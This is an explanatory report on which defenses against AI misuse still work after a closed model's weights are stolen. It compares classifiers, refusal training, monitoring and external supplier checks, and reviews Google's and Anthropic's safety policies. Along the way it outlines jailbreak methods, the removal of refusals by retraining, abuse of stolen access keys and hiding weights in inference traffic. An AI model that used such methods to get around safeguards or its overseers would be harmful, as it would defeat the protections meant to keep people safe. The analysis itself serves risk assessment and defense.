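# Which Defenses Against AI Misuse Still Work After a Model's Weights Are Stolen

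## What weight theft gives an attacker, and where each safeguard runs

Weight theft means copying a closed AI model's weights without the developer's permission. The weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their strongest models private and sell access to the models over the internet. They also try to stop customers from using the models for serious harm, such as making a chemical weapon or breaking into computer systems. Their methods, called deployment safeguards, are training models to decline harmful requests, running programs that screen questions and answers, monitoring usage, and banning accounts.

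Many of these safeguards run on the developer's own computers, so they don't apply when a thief runs the model elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of research on AI risks, found no confirmed and publicly documented weight theft as of December 2025. Evidence about what would happen after a theft therefore comes from knowledge of how these systems work and from comparable cases.

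### Weights, and what it takes to run them

A large language model generates text through a long series of simple calculations, a process called inference. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. In outline, a layer of the model takes such a list, *x*, multiplies it by a table of weights, *W*, adds a second set of learned numbers, *b*, and passes the result, *Wx + b*, through a fixed function to the next layer. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. Inference doesn't change *W* or *b*, so a copy of the file that stores them works the same on another machine.

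The main analysis of how thieves might get that file is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organization RAND, which interviewed about 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and put the cost of inference at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that rate, $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens.

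Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) assumes that a non-expert who wants to build a weapon would need only dozens of queries over weeks or months. At RAND's rate, even a hundred exchanges of 5,000 tokens each would cost about $2.50. That rate leaves out the cost of getting started. RAND expected the largest models to take up terabytes, and the whole model normally has to fit in the memory of the machines that run it. One terabyte needs thirteen chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A thief can buy or rent such machines, but could not run a model that size on a laptop.

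The thief also needs the model's architecture, the plan for how the tables of weights fit together. RAND considered it harder to protect than the weights, because an engineer can carry it in their head and many employees need to know it. Sella Nevo, whose team at RAND did the analysis, said in an interview that a thief cannot always work out the full architecture from the weights and needs some understanding of machine learning (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*). He thought these obstacles were small compared with producing the weights from scratch. In RAND's words, a successful attacker gets a company's crown jewels and "the nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them".

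Stealing a model's weights does not give the attacker the know-how used to produce them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) describes that know-how as spread across code, documents, conversations and people's expertise, not held in a single file. A thief may therefore have a finished model but be unable to build its successor. Nevo thought this matters for competition between countries, because a stolen model becomes outdated, but hardly matters for misuse. A model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after the developer has released a better one.

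The difficulty of stealing weights depends on the attacker. RAND grades a developer's weight security by which attackers it can probably keep out: amateurs (SL1), professionals making opportunistic attempts (SL2), crime syndicates and insiders (SL3), most standard operations of leading state-backed hackers (SL4), and most top-priority operations of the most capable states (SL5). RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024. Thiergart (2025), co-lead of an industry task force on weight security, estimated in the talk *Security* that most leading developers were between SL2 and SL3.

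*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) lists the large size of the weights and the predictability of what a model processes and outputs as advantages for defenders. It also lists the enormous number of calls customers make to the model every day as an advantage for attackers. An intruder who controls the server could try to hide pieces of the weights in that traffic.

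### A harmful request on a hosted service

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published enough about its safeguards for an outsider to trace how they handle a request. Suppose someone with a basic scientific education wants to make a chemical weapon and sends Claude a first question.

The user sends the question from an account. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) mentions defenses against fraudulent sign-ups. The account also links the question to the same person's later ones. Most customers get the standard safeguards. Customers whose legitimate work would trigger the filters can apply for an exemption, and Anthropic's staff then manually check whether the organization is genuine and how well it protects its own systems.

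The next safeguard is a classifier, a separate program that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic's classifiers are language models that the company trained on artificial examples of harmful and harmless exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* counts the computing power they use separately from the main model's, which is consistent with their being separate programs. For some kinds of misuse, such as spam or malware, the service can also respond to a classifier's warning by adding instructions to the system prompt, the text that a developer places ahead of the user's message, to steer the answer.

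If the question gets through, it reaches the weights, where refusal training takes effect. That training has changed the numbers in *W* and *b* so that, after a request for help with a weapon, the most probable next tokens spell out a refusal. Anthropic does not rely on refusal training alone. It wrote in 2025 that many widely known jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) could defeat the refusals of most models without classifiers.

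If the model begins to answer, a second classifier checks the text as it appears. An October 2024 plan that accompanied Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), the company's framework for matching safeguards to a model's dangers, described how this would work. The classifier would update its score as the model produced tokens, so a dangerous answer could be stopped partway through.

The service normally logs the exchange. For some business customers with zero data retention, it analyzes prompts and answers and then discards them. In September 2026 Anthropic introduced an alternative in which the records can stay in the customer's own cloud storage, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Alerts from the automated systems go to the customer, and nobody at Anthropic reads them. So even on a hosted service,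 a safeguard can depend on someone other than the developer.

Slower programs review the traffic afterward. They can outperform the real-time classifiers because no user is waiting for them to finish. In the 2024 plan, a cheap model would skim the exchanges and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one. Anthropic also summarizes single interactions, then checks the summaries together for problems with an account. Someone who needs dozens of answers leaves a lot of evidence for this kind of review, even if each question looks innocent by itself.

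Finally, Anthropic can warn the user or close the account. It can also retrain its classifiers against a newly found jailbreak, which makes the jailbreak less effective for every other customer too.

According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, and Fable adds safeguards, particularly for cybersecurity and biology. If any of those safeguards run outside the weights, they would not constrain someone who stole the shared model.

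### The same request on a thief's server

The thief copies the weights onto other machines, starts the inference software and types the same question. The software only has to split the question into tokens, use the weights to turn the tokens into probabilities, and generate a reply from those probabilities.

| Step on the hosted service | Where it runs | On the thief's server |
|---|---|---|
| Account check | Developer's login systems | Gone; the thief needs no account |
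| Input classifier | Separate program beside the model | Gone |
| Refusal training | Inside the weights | Present until the thief removes it |
| Output classifier | Separate program beside the model | Gone |
| Log | Developer's or customer's storage | Gone, or in the thief's own hands |
| Later review | Developer's programs and staff | Gone |
| Ban | Developer's account systems | Gone; the developer has no account to close |

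The classifiers and everything else in the table except refusal training are service safeguards, which run on the developer's systems around the model. A thief who copied the classifiers along with the model would have no reason to switch them on. Refusal training is a built-in safeguard, which means it is part of the weights and is copied with them.

A model's trained refusals are stolen along with its weights, but the copy runs without the classifiers and monitoring around the developer's own version. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), research has shown that retraining on relatively few examples can remove such refusals while the model keeps its full capabilities. A less skilled thief might not need to retrain the model. Anthropic put classifiers around its models because jailbreaks could get past the refusals, and those jailbreaks would work on a copy without classifiers. The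 thief can try as many prompts as the hardware allows, no one sees the failed attempts, and a prompt that works once will keep working because the developer cannot update the copy.

The person who steals a model may also not be the person who misuses it. Anthropic considers two versions of the threat. In one, the thief keeps a private copy. In the other, the thief removes the safeguards and makes the model widely available. In the second case, someone seeking a chemical weapon needs no hacking ability, only a download and the machines to run it, or an account with someone who has them.

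RAND's "nearly" still matters here because an attacker with an answer from the model has yet to turn it into a weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions controls on the materials for a biological attack, such as reagents. These controls are external defenses, meaning that someone other than the developer runs them, and stealing the weights does not disable them.

### What weight theft is not

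People sometimes use "stealing a model" for acts, such as jailbreaking a hosted model, that leave the developer with much more control than weight theft does. A jailbreaker may write a request in Morse code or in a language that was rare in the training data, or split a harmful task into harmless-looking questions. One public effort collected more than 60,000 successful attacks. But the weights stay where they are, every attempt passes through the developer's systems, and the answers may be worse. In Anthropic's tests, jailbroken answers usually lacked details that answers from a version of the model without safeguards included.

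Stealing an access key is different from stealing the weights. A key is a string of characters that identifies a customer to the service, and whoever holds it can send requests in that customer's name. If the customer is exempt from the classifiers, the thief's requests are exempt too. That makes some keys valuable, and Anthropic pays outside firms to look for leaked ones. It also continues to monitor the customers it has exempted. Once the company notices the theft, it can end the thief's access by cancelling the key, but it cannot cut off access to a copied weights file.

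Distillation, which means training another model on the first model's answers, is a less clear case. RAND includes it among its 38 ways of stealing weights because its analysis covers mimicry as well as copying. It also includes model extraction, in which an attacker tries to work out the actual weights from a large number of answers, which is difficult because there are so many weights. Under this report's narrower definition, distillation is not weight theft. The imitator has to collect the answers through the hosted service, where the safeguards are running, and then pay to train a new model, which has its own weights and may not match the original.

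Better training data can narrow that difference. Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, reported Xint's account of a flaw in an OpenAI process called compaction. The flaw let researchers move reasoning traces, the intermediate steps a model writes before it answers, from one model to another. That could make distillation cheaper. The original developer's service safeguards don't apply to the imitation, and its maker decides what it will refuse.

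A user who downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, is in nearly the same technical position as a thief. Both can run the model privately and retrain it, and the developer cannot recall it. But a developer that plans to publish weights can, before release, filter dangerous material out of the training data and test what the model can do after hostile retraining. OpenAI ran such tests on its gpt-oss models and reported that the retrained versions stayed below its threshold for high capability. A developer that expects to keep its weights private may have put more of its effort into classifiers and monitoring, so stolen weights could be more dangerous than published ones of equal ability.

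They are also likely to be more capable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that leading closed models were less than a year ahead of leading open-weight ones. For misuse, that lead is most of what a thief gains over someone who downloads a free model, and it complicates Nevo's point about aging. A stolen model remains just as dangerous after its developer releases a better one. The theft matters less once anyone can download an equally capable model, but only because the same danger is then available to everybody.

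## A test for sorting defenses by who controls them

To follow one chatbot request, it was enough to know where each safeguard runs. Defenses against misuse also include suppliers who check their customers, courts that order files taken down, and companies that patch their own software. Three questions sort this wider set by what a theft of the weights does to each defense:

- Who operates it?
- Can someone who holds the weights switch it off or remove it, and at what cost?
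- Must an attacker still get past it to do harm?

### Applying the three questions

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* states that monitoring, classifiers and bans all require control over access to the model, so a developer cannot apply them to everyone once the weights are public. They fail for the same reason when the weights are stolen.

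Knowing who operates a defense is not always enough to tell whether it still works after the weights are stolen. Some of Anthropic's business customers receive the misuse alerts themselves, but they get no alerts from a thief's server, so their monitoring is one of the safeguards that stop working after theft.

Some safeguards are much easier to remove than others. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone with a model can trivially disable the filters around it. Removing built-in safeguards takes more work. The thief needs training examples, computing time and some skill, and may damage the model's other abilities in the process. Casper and colleagues think that enough retraining can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removal laborious. Sometimes getting past built-in safeguards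 takes very little work. When the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers overcame the refusals by trying those tasks a few more times.

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is a borderline case. The model never learned the material, so a thief would have to teach it rather than just remove a refusal. But the gap in knowledge is still part of the weights, and more training can fill it, so filtering counts as a built-in safeguard, though it may be a hard one to undo.

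The defenses an attacker must still get past depend on the harm. Someone who wants a biological weapon needs physical materials and may have to order them from a company that checks its customers. Someone who wants to break into a hospital's network needs no such supplier but must get past the hospital's own security. An analyst therefore has to name the harm before counting an external defense, and should also ask whether the attacker could take another route, since one supplier's check achieves little if a competitor sells the same thing without checking.

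| Effect of theft | Who operates the defense | What the holder of the weights can do | Must the attacker still get past it? | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gone at once (service safeguards) | The developer, or a customer or partner that handles the hosted traffic | Run the model without it, at no cost | No | Classifiers, usage monitoring, identity checks, account bans |
| Removable at a cost (built-in safeguards) | Nobody; the developer put it into the weights during training | Retrain the model or find prompts that get around the safeguard | Yes, until it is removed | Refusal training, filtered training data |
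| Untouched (external defenses) | Suppliers, courts, health agencies, intended victims | Nothing through the weights; the attacker has to deceive the operator, overcome the defense or go another way | Yes, if the planned harm runs through it | Customer checks on dangerous materials, software patches, emergency response |

"Untouched" means only that the theft leaves the defense running. A supplier with careless checks before the theft will have careless checks afterward.

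The table has no row for weight security because measures such as server access controls, employee vetting and limits on outgoing data only make theft less likely. They don't limit what someone does with a usable copy. The same is true of encryption. A thief with an encrypted file and no key cannot run the model, so the theft has not yet succeeded, and once the thief gets the key, the encryption no longer helps. A developer can have excellent weight security and no defense that works after a theft, or the reverse, so a single "safety" score would hide the difference.

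### The industry's own categories

The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, divides defenses against biological misuse into technical and societal safeguards. Technical safeguards are measures that AI developers, including companies building on another firm's model, can apply to stop users from getting harmful help. Societal safeguards operate outside the model and its immediate surroundings, and include physical controls, regulation, supply-chain security and coordination between organizations.

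This split is close to the one between deployment safeguards and external defenses, but it is too coarse for questions about theft. It counts both classifiers and refusal training as technical, though a stolen copy of the model includes only the refusal training. The Forum also has a finer split that matches the table above almost row for row. Model-level safeguards change the weights, system-level safeguards filter or restrict inputs and outputs, and societal-level safeguards lie outside both the model and the system.

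The Forum also groups safeguards by function, but those groups don't match the ones based on who controls each safeguard. Its list includes identity checks in two places. AI developers verify users before giving them certain capabilities, and companies that sell specialized equipment or hold data on sensitive biological materials verify their customers. The two checks work in much the same way, and stolen credentials can defeat both. But someone who steals the weights bypasses the developer's check and may still have to pass the equipment seller's.

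Some societal safeguards also depend on developers. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that AI companies share intelligence about misuse with the firms that make DNA to order, and help them build better screening tools. Tools already delivered keep working after a theft, but the developer cannot report how people are misusing the stolen copy because it cannot see that use. The DNA firms would still screen orders, but with less information than if the misuse had happened on the developer's hosted service.

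The Forum's list doesn't cover theft, because it deals with people who have legitimate access to a model and leaves out measures that protect the model itself. This omission matters for one of the Forum's main arguments, that developers should combine imperfect safeguards so that "they fail independently of each other", because whether safeguards fail independently depends on which failures one considers.

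### What theft does to a risk estimate

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 100 people try to use a hosted model for a serious crime. The developer's deployment safeguards stop 95 of them. The other five reach an external check, such as a supplier that examines orders, which stops 60% of them, or three people. The remaining two succeed.

Now suppose someone steals the weights, strips out the refusals and makes the model available to all 100 people. The deployment safeguards stop nobody, but the external check still stops 60%, so 40 people succeed. An analyst who still counts the developer's safeguards would estimate that two succeed, which is too low by a factor of 20.

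Before anyone knows whether a theft will happen, both outcomes have to go into the estimate. With a 10% chance of theft, the expected number of successes is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 40 = 5.8. Theft accounts for 4 of the 5.8, even though it probably won't occur. In general, let *N* be the number of attempts, *d* the share that deployment safeguards stop, *e* the share of the remainder that the external check stops, and *t* the chance of theft. Then:

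expected successes = *N* × (1 − *e*) × [(1 − *t*) × (1 − *d*) + *t*]

The two terms in the square brackets represent the two ways an attempt at misuse can get past the developer. The first is that the weights haven't been stolen but the developer's defenses fail to stop the attempt. The second is that the weights have been stolen, so the attempt never faces those defenses. With *d* at 95%, the second term is larger than the first once the chance of theft passes about 4.8%.

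The formula also gives a way to compare improvements:

| Change to the example | Successes without theft | Successes after theft | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 40 | 5.8 |
| Deployment safeguards stop 99 of 100, up from 95 | 0.4 | 40 | 4.4 |
| Chance of theft falls from 10% to 5% | 2 | 40 | 3.9 |
| External check stops 80%, up from 60% | 1 | 20 | 2.9 |

Better deployment safeguards cut successes on the hosted service by four fifths, but they cut the expected total by only a quarter. Even perfect safeguards could not bring the expected total below 4. The external check does best because it works in both cases. This ranking follows from the invented numbers and leaves out cost. Improving a classifier may be far cheaper than improving the checks of every supplier in the world.

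The example also assumes the worst case, in which the stolen copy refuses no one. If refusals still worked against the less skilled attackers and stopped 20 of the 100, then 32 would succeed after a theft and the expected total would be 5.0. The example also leaves out a factor that would raise the total, which is that attackers could ask the unrestricted model how to get around the external check. If that lowered the check's success rate after a theft from 60% to 40%, the expected total would rise to 7.8.

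Real estimates need better inputs than these. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk of a scenario without a language model, using historical frequencies, incident reports and case studies, and has an expert in the field review each scenario. It then estimates how much a model adds to that risk. The chance of theft is harder to estimate this way because there was no confirmed public case as of the end of 2025, and so no historical frequency to start from. An analyst has to argue from the strength of a company's security and the attackers likely to test it.

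### Layers that fail together

The 95% figure for deployment safeguards could come from several layers that are each much weaker. For example, the input classifier might miss 40% of dangerous requests, refusal training might fail on half of the requests that reach it, and the output classifier might miss a quarter of the resulting answers. Of 100 attempts, 40 would get past the input classifier, 20 of those would get an answer, and 5 answers would reach the user.

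That multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, meaning that one layer's failure doesn't change the probability that the next will fail. This is already doubtful on a hosted service, where a prompt in an obscure language might cause both the classifiers and the model to fail. Theft violates the assumption outright, because taking the weights bypasses the input and output classifiers in a single act, which reliability engineers call a common-cause failure.

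Theft makes all three of the developer's layers fail together, so adjusting each layer's failure rate separately and multiplying the results underestimates the risk. Suppose the chance of theft is 10%. The input classifier fails in 40% of cases without theft and in all cases with it, so its overall failure rate is 46%. By the same reasoning, the rate rises from 50% to 55% for refusal training and from 25% to 32.5% for the output classifier. Each of these rates is correct, but multiplying them treats one theft as three independent events. The result is that about 8 attempts in 100 get past the developer, when the correct number is 14.5. After the external check, the same method gives 3.3 successes, when the correct number is 5.8.

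A developer that adds a fourth classifier gains another layer of protection against jailbreaks but none against misuse of stolen weights. The Frontier Model Forum's advice to combine technical and societal safeguards is more useful here, because stealing the weights does not disable a supplier's check on orders. But external defenses can also fail together. If every supplier compares orders with the same database of dangerous sequences, a sequence missing from the database gets past all of them.

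### Whether thieves would misuse or share the model

One objection to the example is that the people able to steal a model are not the people who would commit the crime. RAND expected that only the most capable states could steal the best-protected weights. A state that wanted a rival's model for economic or military reasons would gain little by giving it to terrorists. Sharing the model would also give away the state's advantage and might reveal the theft.

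This is a good reason to lower the estimate. If only one theft in five led to misuse, the chance of a theft that leads to misuse would be 2% in the example, not 10%. Expected successes would fall from 5.8 to about 2.8, of which 0.8 would come through theft. The deployment safeguards still wouldn't work on the stolen copy, so an analyst who makes this argument should lower the chance of misuse and leave the value of those safeguards at zero.

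The argument is also much weaker for some harms than for others. The thief and the eventual attacker may well be different people with different aims in the case of biological weapons, but they could easily be the same for cyberattacks, because criminal groups and state-backed hackers are on RAND's list of likely thieves and already break into computer systems routinely. Thiergart also estimates that in 2025, some attackers weaker than the strongest states could have stolen most leading developers' weights.

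A thief who intends to keep the copy private may also change their mind or lose control of it. An employee could leak it, or a second thief could steal it and release it. Casper and colleagues report that people have retrained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. These cases are weak evidence about whether a thief would release a model, because downloading a published model is usually legal, while releasing a stolen one invites an investigation. But they suggest that if a thief did release one, others would soon strip its refusals for people who couldn't do it themselves.

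### Whether theft adds much to open-weight models

The other objection is that an attacker who can download a model nearly as good for free gains little from a stolen one. This objection relies on the idea of marginal risk, the risk that something adds to what people can already do by other means. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a framework for assessing it. An analyst specifies the threat, describes the risk and defenses that exist without the open model, looks for evidence of what the model adds, considers how easily defenders could respond to that addition, and states the assumptions behind the answer. The framework was written for published weights, but the same steps work for stolen ones, with the baseline now including the open-weight models people already have.

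The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that a model adds little risk if it only repeats what is already easy to get elsewhere. It also notes that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with those other sources.

In the invented example, suppose the 100 attackers can download an open-weight model that is good enough for 75 of their attempts but too weak for the other 25. The external check stops 45 of those 75, so 30 succeed without any theft. If the stronger model's weights are stolen, 40 succeed. A 10% chance of theft therefore adds one expected success, compared with 3.8 when the attackers had no alternative.

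But the developer's own safeguards also matter less. Most of the people they block can download the other model, so perfecting the safeguards would prevent less than one success, while raising the external check from 60% to 80% would prevent about 15. The Frontier Model Forum similarly wrote that safeguards on proprietary models may become obsolete once other developers train equally capable models without them, and that societal safeguards are then especially important. If the objection is right, it strengthens the case for defenses outside the developer's control.

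How accurate it is depends on the 25 attempts for which only the stolen model would do. No one has measured that number directly, but several groups have estimated how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. The newest estimate, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), compared scores on a common index on December 3, 2026. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that a publicly available closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. These lags grow every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. Kimi's was only 64 days when its weights came out on November 4.

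Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed models by an average of four months between January and late May 2026, up from three months in its previous estimate. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. A stricter test, requiring the open-weight model to score higher than the closed one, would have put the gap at six months.

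For hacking ability, the lag seems longer. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in October that the top open-weight model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on Epoch's cybersecurity index, scoring 160 against the leaders' 171. They warned that some scores rest on only a few tests. AISI's tests of an earlier version, GLM-5.2, put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI cautioned against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results, so those results are a poor guide to how well models can help with biological or chemical weapons.

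A gap of a few months between models can also hide a large difference in what they can do. In July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the open-weight model Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, while the strongest closed models achieved it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The testers had switched off the system-level safeguards on the American closed models, so the test is close to the comparison that matters for theft, between a freely downloadable model and a closed model without its filters.

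Differences like that may not last long. By the end of September, Anthropic's researchers judged that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, an ability they had first seen in Claude Mythos Preview five months before. They also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Anthropic sells a competing product and has an interest in the comparison. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that its researchers separately got GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. Anyone planning that kind of attack in late 2026 can use GLM-5.3 instead of stealing another model's weights.

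Theft does take away the defenders' head start. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had anything similar. If someone had stolen the weights and shared them in the first week, attackers would have had the same model almost from the start. Even a 93-day lead helps when a flaw takes months to find and fix across thousands of systems.

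The published estimates probably understate that lead, for two reasons given by Epoch AI. First, open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their makers tune them harder for the public ones. An undated analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, *how far behind are open models*, found a gap of roughly eight to ten months on private tests and four to six on public ones. Second, leading companies do not always release their best models. This matters for theft because the estimates cover only closed models with known test scores, while an intruder inside a developer's network might copy one that nobody outside has seen.

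Judging each danger only against what is already available has a further problem. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a slippery slope in the case of open-weight releases. If each new model is allowed to be slightly more dangerous than the last, the total danger can rise without limit, and no one can withdraw the earlier models. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) raises the same concern about small increases that accumulate. Theft can contribute to this, because a stolen model that spreads becomes part of what is already available, and the next theft will then seem to add less danger.

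## How developers' policies treat safeguards and theft

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a policy on how they judge whether a model is safe enough to release. The three companies largely avoid the mistake in the invented example above, which was to count classifiers and account bans as protection against someone who has stolen the weights. They list measures against theft separately from measures against misuse of a hosted model, and none of them relies on a classifier where they discuss stolen weights. But their case for safety from stolen models depends heavily on the theft not happening, and they sometimes combine both kinds of measure in one risk rating.

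### Google's separate tests for security and deployment

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) divides the company's protective measures into two categories. Security mitigations aim to prevent anyone from copying or altering the weights without permission. Deployment mitigations, such as safety training, monitoring, user verification and account moderation, aim to prevent misuse of the models that Google offers to outsiders. Google protects the weights because their release could allow "the removal of any safeguards trained into or deployed with the model".

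The separation affects what Google has to establish before it goes ahead with a dangerous model. The framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a severe risk without protective measures. Once a model reaches one of these levels for misuse, Google checks whether the weights are secure enough, even if the model will stay inside the company. If Google plans to offer the model to outsiders, it also checks whether the deployment mitigations have reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level. This division is sensible because an internal model can still be stolen. A model offered to outsiders has to pass both tests, so good classifiers cannot make up for poor weight security.

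Google recommends a security level for each kind of danger, but a model that falls short can still pass the security test if its protection matches what other companies give to similar models. This is the marginal-risk argument again. If every company measures itself against the others, none has a reason to improve first. Google acknowledges part of the problem, writing that its recommended levels will only be effective if the whole field adopts them.

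For models that could help with cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, Google recommends a level it calls 2+. This is RAND's SL2 with extra measures, such as background checks and staff who look for insider threats, to protect against insiders and well-resourced groups without state backing. Google recommends SL3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI development, and SL4 for one that could fully automate the work of its AI research teams. Google therefore recommends stronger protection for a model that could help build other powerful models than for one that could help someone make a biological weapon.

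Google stops at security level 2+ for weapons because it believes the people who would gain most from a model's help have few resources. It argues that they are unlikely to be as good at stealing weights as the crime syndicates and insiders in the third of RAND's five grades of attacker. This argument doesn't account for a thief who publishes the weights for others to use.

### Anthropic's eight routes to a weapon

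Anthropic treats that possibility as a separate threat. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists eight ways someone might get a model's sustained help with a known type of chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic redacted one. Several involve a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer almost any question on a forbidden subject.

| Route | Why Anthropic thought it rare or unlikely | What that reason depends on |
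|---|---|---|
| 1. A publicly known universal jailbreak | It knew of none that had worked since it upgraded its classifiers in May 2025 | Classifiers and quick repairs |
| 2. A universal jailbreak the attacker finds alone | Extensive testing had found few, and most seemed to make the answers worse | Classifiers |
| 3. A universal jailbreak from someone else, such as a black-market seller | The seller would have to keep it from Anthropic, which pays up to $45,000 for one | Classifiers and rewards for reporting |
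| 4. A customer's exemption from the classifiers | Anthropic vets exempt customers, monitors their use and searches for leaked keys | Account controls and monitoring |
| 5. Stolen weights that the attacker uses privately | Most attackers would find the weights very hard to steal | Weight security |
| 6. Stolen weights that the thief strips of safeguards and shares | The weights are hard to steal, and Anthropic would act against a copy it noticed | Weight security, then takedowns |
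| 7. Redacted | | |
| 8. Innocent-looking questions that add up to real help | The classifiers' design limits what an attacker can learn this way | Classifiers |

Routes 1, 2, 3 and 8 depend mainly on classifiers, and route 4 depends on account controls. These are all service safeguards, so none would work on a thief's server. Anthropic accepts this, describing route 5 as a way to obtain a private model "without ASL-3 Safeguards". ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is the company's name for the stricter protections it gives its stronger models. The company also doesn't suggest that refusal training would hold back someone with the weights.

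Some of Anthropic's reasons for confidence about jailbreaks would also no longer apply after a theft. In an earlier analysis, the company expected effective public jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. An attacker who needed help for weeks or months would struggle to finish the project if they lost access each time Anthropic repaired a jailbreak, but someone who had stolen the weights would not face these interruptions.

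Anthropic makes a different argument for routes 5 and 6. It believes that theft would be difficult for most attackers, though it excludes sophisticated insiders and state-backed attackers from this claim. The company devotes several pages to jailbreaks but a few sentences to stolen weights, and puts the details of its security in an appendix.

For route 6, Anthropic adds that the thief would have to make the model widely available without the company noticing and shutting it down. Shutting down someone else's copy normally requires a hosting company's cooperation or a court order, so this part of the argument relies on an external defense. That defense also works only against copies Anthropic can find, and the company might never find copies that the thief shared privately.

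An undated post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argues that a developer's weights can be no safer than the computers of the companies that host them. It also argues that Anthropic probably could not keep out a corporate espionage team working at one of those companies, although it had committed to doing so. The first point is hard to dispute, since a weakness in a host's security also exposes any model stored there. The second is an outsider's judgment about security measures that Anthropic mostly keeps confidential.

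### Why the argument for weaker models survives theft

In February, Anthropic kept its less capable models (Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and a number of older ones) under lighter protections, called ASL-2. It argued that these models add little catastrophic risk because they could give attackers only limited help "even if fully accessible to them". Because the argument assumes full access, it does not depend on safeguards and also applies to stolen models.

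Anthropic also tested the models roughly as a thief would have them. In one trial, participants had two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some could use the internet but not Claude, and others used a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Participants without Claude scored 25%, those using Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and those using the stronger Opus 4 scored 63%.

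Sonnet 4 users scored about 1.7 times as high as people without the model, and Opus 4 users about 2.5 times as high. Anthropic's threshold for stricter protections was 2.8 times, and all the participants who used Opus 4 made critical errors. Anthropic gave Opus 4 the stricter protections anyway, because the company was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for them. On one long virology task with a threshold of 0.8, Sonnet 4 scored 0.635, while Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's most capable model in February, scored 0.912.

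If Anthropic had run the trial with refusals and classifiers switched on, a low score might only have meant that the safeguards worked, and Anthropic would have learned little about a stolen copy.

The argument still has two weaknesses. First, a plan that scores 1.7 times as high is a real improvement, and Anthropic had to judge how much improvement would be dangerous. The company admits that it is hard to tell from such scores how useful Claude would be over a months-long project, partly because experts disagree about how much hands-on skill matters. Second, a thief with the weights could go beyond full access to the tested model by retraining it on specialist material to make it more capable.

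In February, Anthropic made a similar argument about novel weapons, meaning agents deliberately engineered to be worse than known ones. Its classifiers did not yet cover all the relevant uses, but it rated the risk as low because Opus 4.6 was not capable enough. It did warn that a sophisticated thief might be able to restore dangerous knowledge that Anthropic had kept out of the training data. This kind of argument gets weaker as models become more capable, and the company then has to rely more on preventing theft of the weights.

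### What had changed by August 2026

That had begun to happen by Anthropic's second Risk Report, published on August 14. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its February rating for biological and chemical risk from very low to low after discovering a long gap in its classifiers' coverage. The gap gave contractors unfiltered answers but not the weights, so it doesn't affect the case against routes 5 and 6.

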